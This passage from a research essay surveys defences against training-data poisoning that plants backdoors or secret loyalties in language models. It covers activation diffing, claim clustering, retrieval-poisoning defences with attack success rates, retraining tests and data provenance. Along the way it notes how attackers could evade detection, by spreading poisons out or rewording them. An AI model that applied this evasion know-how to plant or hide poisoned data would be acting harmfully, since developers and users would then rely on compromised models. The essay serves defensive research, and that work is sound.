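A developer can also train the model and then examine what changed. Draganov and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which the difference between a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning revealed what the training had been about. Vetter and colleagues made a similar comparison in four open models. Training that caused misalignment had strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening individual features in a normal model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in a misaligned model nearly restored its normal behaviour. The comparison therefore found features that affect behaviour without anyone having to recognise the harm in the training text.

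Different harmful datasets may leave similar traces in a model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that models with emergent misalignment converge on a shared direction for general misalignment, even when their training sets differ. A defender could look for that direction without knowing which data caused it. This might miss a secret loyalty, though, since a model can favour one politician without becoming broadly malicious.

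The results of such comparisons depend on how researchers made the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a planted behaviour became harder to read from the activations when the researchers generated the training data differently. The choice of comparison model also mattered. These methods may therefore be less dependable against an unknown attacker than they appear in experiments where researchers planted the behaviour themselves.

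Questioning the trained model gave mixed results. Draganov and colleagues asked models with a constant preference for Reagan about their loyalties and favourite things. A GPT-5 judge reported something wrong every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. When the preference appeared only after a trigger, the rate ranged from zero to 80% across four models, compared with 10% for a clean one, and the judge never identified the backdoor.

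## How can a planted group be told from an ordinary one?

Suppose claim clustering groups the seven Bramble documents together. The simplest explanation is that Bramble really does suggest walks, since people who write about the same thing tend to make the same claims. When a company launches a model, hundreds of news sites repeat the press release. Novelists often write about machines that turn on their makers, safety researchers discuss the same few experiments in which an AI deceived someone, and resellers copy product manuals. All of this produces tight groups of claims about AI without anyone planting them.

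### Clean data forms tight groups too

Activation clustering on images had the same problem. Chen and colleagues suggested a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15 for the silhouette score, but *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* had to raise it to 0.52 for a wide network and 0.29 for a narrow one to avoid false alarms on clean photographs.

With a cutoff of 0.52, the test missed 11 of 18 attacks. In seven of those 11, 2-means had put 88% to 98% of the poisons in a group with almost no clean images. The clustering had worked in those seven, but the score didn't distinguish the result from an ordinary class.

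*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) reports a similar case with a program that recognises malicious software. When the program was trained on clean data, one class split into groups of 4% and 96%, with a silhouette score of 0.36. Both the size test and the silhouette test would have flagged that class as poisoned.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared sets of clean images with sets that also contained images carrying a trigger. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored near the top. The triggers exploited weaknesses that nobody had planted, so the sets containing them unsurprisingly didn't stand out. The high scores of the clean sets matter more for telling a planted group from an ordinary one.

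### A thousand false alarms

Even a good test would produce mostly false alarms, because planted groups are rare. Suppose a corpus yields 100,000 clusters of claims, of which 10 are planted, and a test flags 90% of the planted clusters and 1% of the ordinary ones. It would flag 9 planted clusters and about 1,000 ordinary ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the test would have to flag only about 0.009% of ordinary clusters, or one in 11,000.

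How much this matters depends on what the defender does with the flags. Reviewing each flagged cluster for ten minutes would take about 170 hours, which a large developer could easily manage. Deleting them all without review would remove more than a hundred ordinary clusters for every planted one.

### Two defences with opposite rules

Some chatbots look up documents before answering, a design called *retrieval-augmented generation*. An attacker can plant documents that all give the same wrong answer to a particular question. Two defences from 2026 cluster the retrieved documents and then do opposite things with the clusters.

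Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, remove the cluster that looks most coordinated. They score each cluster of at least three documents by

r · log(n + 1) / σ

where r is the similarity between the cluster's centre and the question, n is the number of documents, and σ is their average distance from the centre. The method deletes the cluster with the highest score, which tends to be large, compact and highly relevant. This suits the attack, because the poisons all push one answer. In 862 of 900 test cases, every retrieved poison fell into a single cluster.

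In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) keep the largest cluster and discard the rest. They then filter out documents whose opening words closely match the question.

The table shows how often the chatbot gave the attacker's answer on three standard sets of questions, with and without each defence. The method that removes a cluster was tested with GPT-4o and the one that keeps the largest cluster with GPT-3.5, so the columns don't show which defence is better.

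| | Remove the compact cluster | Keep the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Documents retrieved per question | 10 | 50 |
| Planted documents per question | 5 | 5 |
| Natural Questions | 40% → 0% | 67% → 3% |
| HotpotQA | 30% → 8% | 87% → 14% |
| MS MARCO | 23% → 2% | 64% → 4% |

Opposite rules can both succeed because the proportion of poisoned documents differs. Five poisoned documents make up half of a set of ten, enough to form the most conspicuous cluster, but only a tenth of a set of fifty, where honest documents can outnumber them. When Munir and colleagues retrieved only five documents, the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time. They attribute this to unreliable clustering of so few documents, but five poisoned documents could also have filled all five places, leaving no honest majority to keep.

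Clustering also contributed less to their defence than the table suggests. On Natural Questions, keeping the largest cluster lowered the attack's success rate from 67% to 33%, while the word-matching filter alone lowered it to 4%. When the researchers reworded the poisons to avoid that filter, clustering discarded about half of them, but also about a third of the clean documents.

The rule that removes a compact cluster can also remove honest documents that agree with one another. Jiao and colleagues tested it on poison-free search results in which several correct documents paraphrased one another. It discarded 36% of the honest documents, and only 72% of answers were correct, compared with 90% on ordinary clean results. An attacker who knew the defence and spread the poisoned documents out still succeeded 23% of the time. Jiao and colleagues leave open how to tell malicious coordination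 from legitimate agreement.

Neither rule carries over directly to training data. In retrieval, the documents all relate to one question, so the defender can compare how much support each answer has, but a training corpus has no such question. If the defender supplied one by comparing all the claims about Bramble's advice, the planted claim might be the only one, and keeping the largest cluster would keep the poisoned data. Across the whole corpus, the largest and most compact clusters would often be well-known facts, and removing those would do obvious damage.

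### What else could give a planted group away?

A defender can look beyond a cluster's shape to where its documents came from, when they appeared and whether their claims are true.

| Signal | What it could catch | What it would miss | Innocent look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common origin | One owner publishing through many sites | Text posted on other people's forums | A chain of local newspapers |
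| Timing | A sudden burst of documents | A campaign spread over years | Coverage of any news event |
| Novelty against older text | An invented fact or habit | Extra support for an old idea, such as machines resisting shutdown | Any new product |
| Conflict with known facts | False claims about familiar subjects | Claims about new systems, fiction and predictions | Recent news and corrections of old errors |
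| Provenance records | Data added outside the normal process | Poison on a public page that the developer collected normally | Legitimate data with poor paperwork |

The study of news stories described earlier traced a network of apparently local news sites to one company, which shows that common origin is a practical signal. Timing and novelty are plausible signals of poisoned training data, but they are untested. Both require knowing when a document first appeared, and a web page's stated date can be wrong.

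Munir and colleagues tested whether conflict with known facts can expose planted documents in retrieval. They had a language model answer each question from memory and then discard documents that strongly contradicted its answer. Against the reworded poisons on Natural Questions, this lowered the attack's success from 32% to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, the check also discarded genuine evidence. As a result, adding it to the full defence raised the original attack's success from 12% to 31%.

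On ten questions about events too recent for the model to know, the check discarded none of the 50 honest documents, but it could no longer recognise false ones. It would have the same problem with claims about a new assistant such as Bramble. Many harmful claims also can't be checked, because they appear in stories or predictions.

Combining signals helps most when innocent clusters rarely show several at once. Suppose a second check keeps 80% of planted clusters and only 5% of innocent ones. Applying it to the 1,009 flagged clusters would leave about 7 planted and 50 innocent, so about one in eight of the remaining clusters would be planted. But some innocent events show two signals together. A product launch, for example, produces a burst of new claims that all trace back to one company. If the first test had already selected many clusters like this, the second might keep half of the innocent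 ones, leaving about 500.

### Training with and without the group

A more direct test asks what the cluster does to a model. Exclusionary reclassification did something similar by checking which labels a network gave to a group it hadn't trained on. Web pages have no labels, so the defender has to compare how two models behave:

1. Train a small model on a sample of the corpus that includes the suspect cluster.
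2. Train an identical model with other text in the cluster's place.
3. Give both models the same prompts, including situations that the cluster's claims describe.
4. Repeat both runs with different random starting points, to see how much the results vary by chance.

Choosing the prompts is the hard part when the poison plants a backdoor. Chen and colleagues rejected older defences based on the data's effect on a classifier's performance, because a defender doesn't have inputs containing the trigger. Claim clustering helps because the defender can base the prompts on the claims. For the Bramble cluster, the defender would tell each model that it is Bramble, describe a user who is stuck, and count how often it suggests a walk. If no document states the claim or the trigger, the defender has to guess which prompts to use.

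A difference between the two models would show that the cluster has an effect, but not that anyone intended it. An accurate product manual in the training data should also change what a model says about the product. This is a version of the argument that backdoors resemble natural features. Still, a developer may want to remove a cluster that makes a model deceptive, whether or not someone planted it.

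The timing of the documents can reverse the result. Tice and colleagues added documents about misbehaving AIs at different stages of training and measured how often the model chose misaligned actions, both before and after the usual further training as an assistant.

| When the model saw the documents | Before assistant training | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| Never, beyond what the web already contains | 45% | 35% |
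| Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Only in the last 9% of pretraining | 67% | 45% |
| Only in a short extra stage at the end | 74% | 46% |

The defender's test has to copy the real training schedule, including the later stages. The same documents would appear beneficial if the defender spread them throughout pretraining and tested the finished assistant, but harmful if the defender added them at the end.

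### Cost, and whether small models are a guide

Each full run by Tice and colleagues, with a model of 6.9 billion parameters, took about 20,000 hours of processor time and cost about $35,000. Testing 1,000 flagged clusters separately would cost around $35 million. If only one of them is harmful and the defender knows which behaviour to look for, repeated halving would isolate it in about ten runs, for roughly $350,000. The defender trains without half of the clusters, checks whether the behaviour disappears, and repeats the process on the half that contains the harmful cluster. This method assumes that a single cluster has a clear effect and that clusters don't interact. The work on poisons that need clean, contrasting data gives reason to doubt this.

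The short extra stage in the table used one billion tokens, so at the same price per token it would cost about $65 per cluster. However, planted documents made up half of that stage. A cluster of 250 documents with 1,000 tokens each would have to be repeated 2,000 times to reach the same share. The test would then measure the cluster's effect at that concentration, which may be far larger than its effect in the real corpus.

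Random variation between training runs could also make an ordinary cluster look planted. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat their runs with different random starting points, so they don't know how much two otherwise identical runs would differ. If the causal test had a false-alarm rate of even 1%, it would wrongly flag about 10 of the 1,000 ordinary clusters.

Results from a small model also may not hold for a large one. In the studies described earlier, larger models kept more of one planted behaviour through later training and less of another. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the amount of data, but say that nobody knows how effects like theirs scale. They used two-choice questions partly because their models couldn't handle long tasks or use tools. If a loyalty depends on planning, a model that can't plan won't show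 it. A clear effect in a small model is therefore a good reason to investigate a cluster, but the lack of one doesn't show that the cluster is harmless.

Instead of training a new model for each cluster, the defender could use *data attribution* on a single trained model, which may take less computation. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour, often by comparing gradients. A document gets a high score if training on it would change the parameters in much the same direction as training on the behaviour itself. The defender can then add up the scores within each cluster.

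This avoids retraining, but the defender still has to name a behaviour to trace. The sum also misses effects that arise only when documents combine. Tice and colleagues suggest attribution as future work. The models they released would suit a trial because the training documents that differ between them are known.

### What it costs to remove innocent text

False alarms would hardly matter if removing innocent clusters did no harm. Results from Tice and colleagues suggest that it does little harm to general ability. Their broad filter removed far more text than 1,000 clusters would usually contain, but the average score on seven tests of ability fell only from 49% to 48%. They replaced the removed text with other documents from the same corpus, so the model still trained on the same amount of text.

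Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points when measured before assistant training, but by only 4 points when measured afterwards, from 35% to 31%. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs instead of filtering lowered the rate after assistant training to 13%. Doing both lowered it to 16%, so filtering added no clear benefit.

Removing text about AI also removes examples of how an AI should behave. Before assistant training, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on tests for traits such as manipulativeness. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned little about what an AI system is like and its answers were closer to random.

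Many of the helpful documents describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and then rejects it. A claim extractor could easily reduce such a story to "the AI considered deceiving its developers", which would put it in the same cluster as stories where the AI goes through with the deception. Deleting that cluster would remove the helpful documents along with the harmful ones. Safety research and corrections of false rumours are at similar risk because they repeat the claims they discuss.

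These findings are a reason to read a flagged cluster before deleting it. A developer could also keep a few documents from each suspicious cluster, which would limit the influence of repetition, or add accurate or well-behaved examples. Tice and colleagues tested adding examples against a general tendency to misbehave, though, not against a specific planted claim.

### Keeping a record of all the data

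Provenance is much easier to establish if the developer has recorded the source of all its training data. A Forethought note proposes that AI companies keep tamper-proof records of all the data that goes into training, as one of three measures against secret loyalties. The others are auditing the trained model and preventing anyone from swapping a widely used model for a different one. Its author suspects that leading companies currently do only the audits.

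The record is meant to stop an attacker, such as an employee or a hacker, from slipping in unchecked data. The company could build it by computing a short digital fingerprint of every file and storing the fingerprints where nobody can alter them, so that any later change to a file would be detectable. It could filter the recorded data before training, or save the data and consult it when an audit of the finished model finds something odd. The note recommends extra caution with data generated partway through training, because an attacker with access to the model could tailor harmless-looking data to that model.

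If someone plants documents on public sites and the company collects them in the normal way, a record of where its training data came from will list them as ordinary web pages. But once the defender knows that one site carried planted text, the record shows what else came from that site and which models trained on it.

Part of this is already practical at scale. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and released the scripts for reconstructing the data. If a website's owner had opted out of AI training by January 2025, the team also removed the site's pages from collections made in earlier years, which requires knowing each page's source. They don't describe their records as tamper-proof, and a company that keeps its data secret would need some other way to let outsiders check its records.

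According to Forethought's note, companies will probably keep full records by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI will have made the engineering easier. But the infrastructure may take a long time to build. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, companies may have to rely on audits without a complete record of the training data. The note describes such audits as inadequate in the long run.
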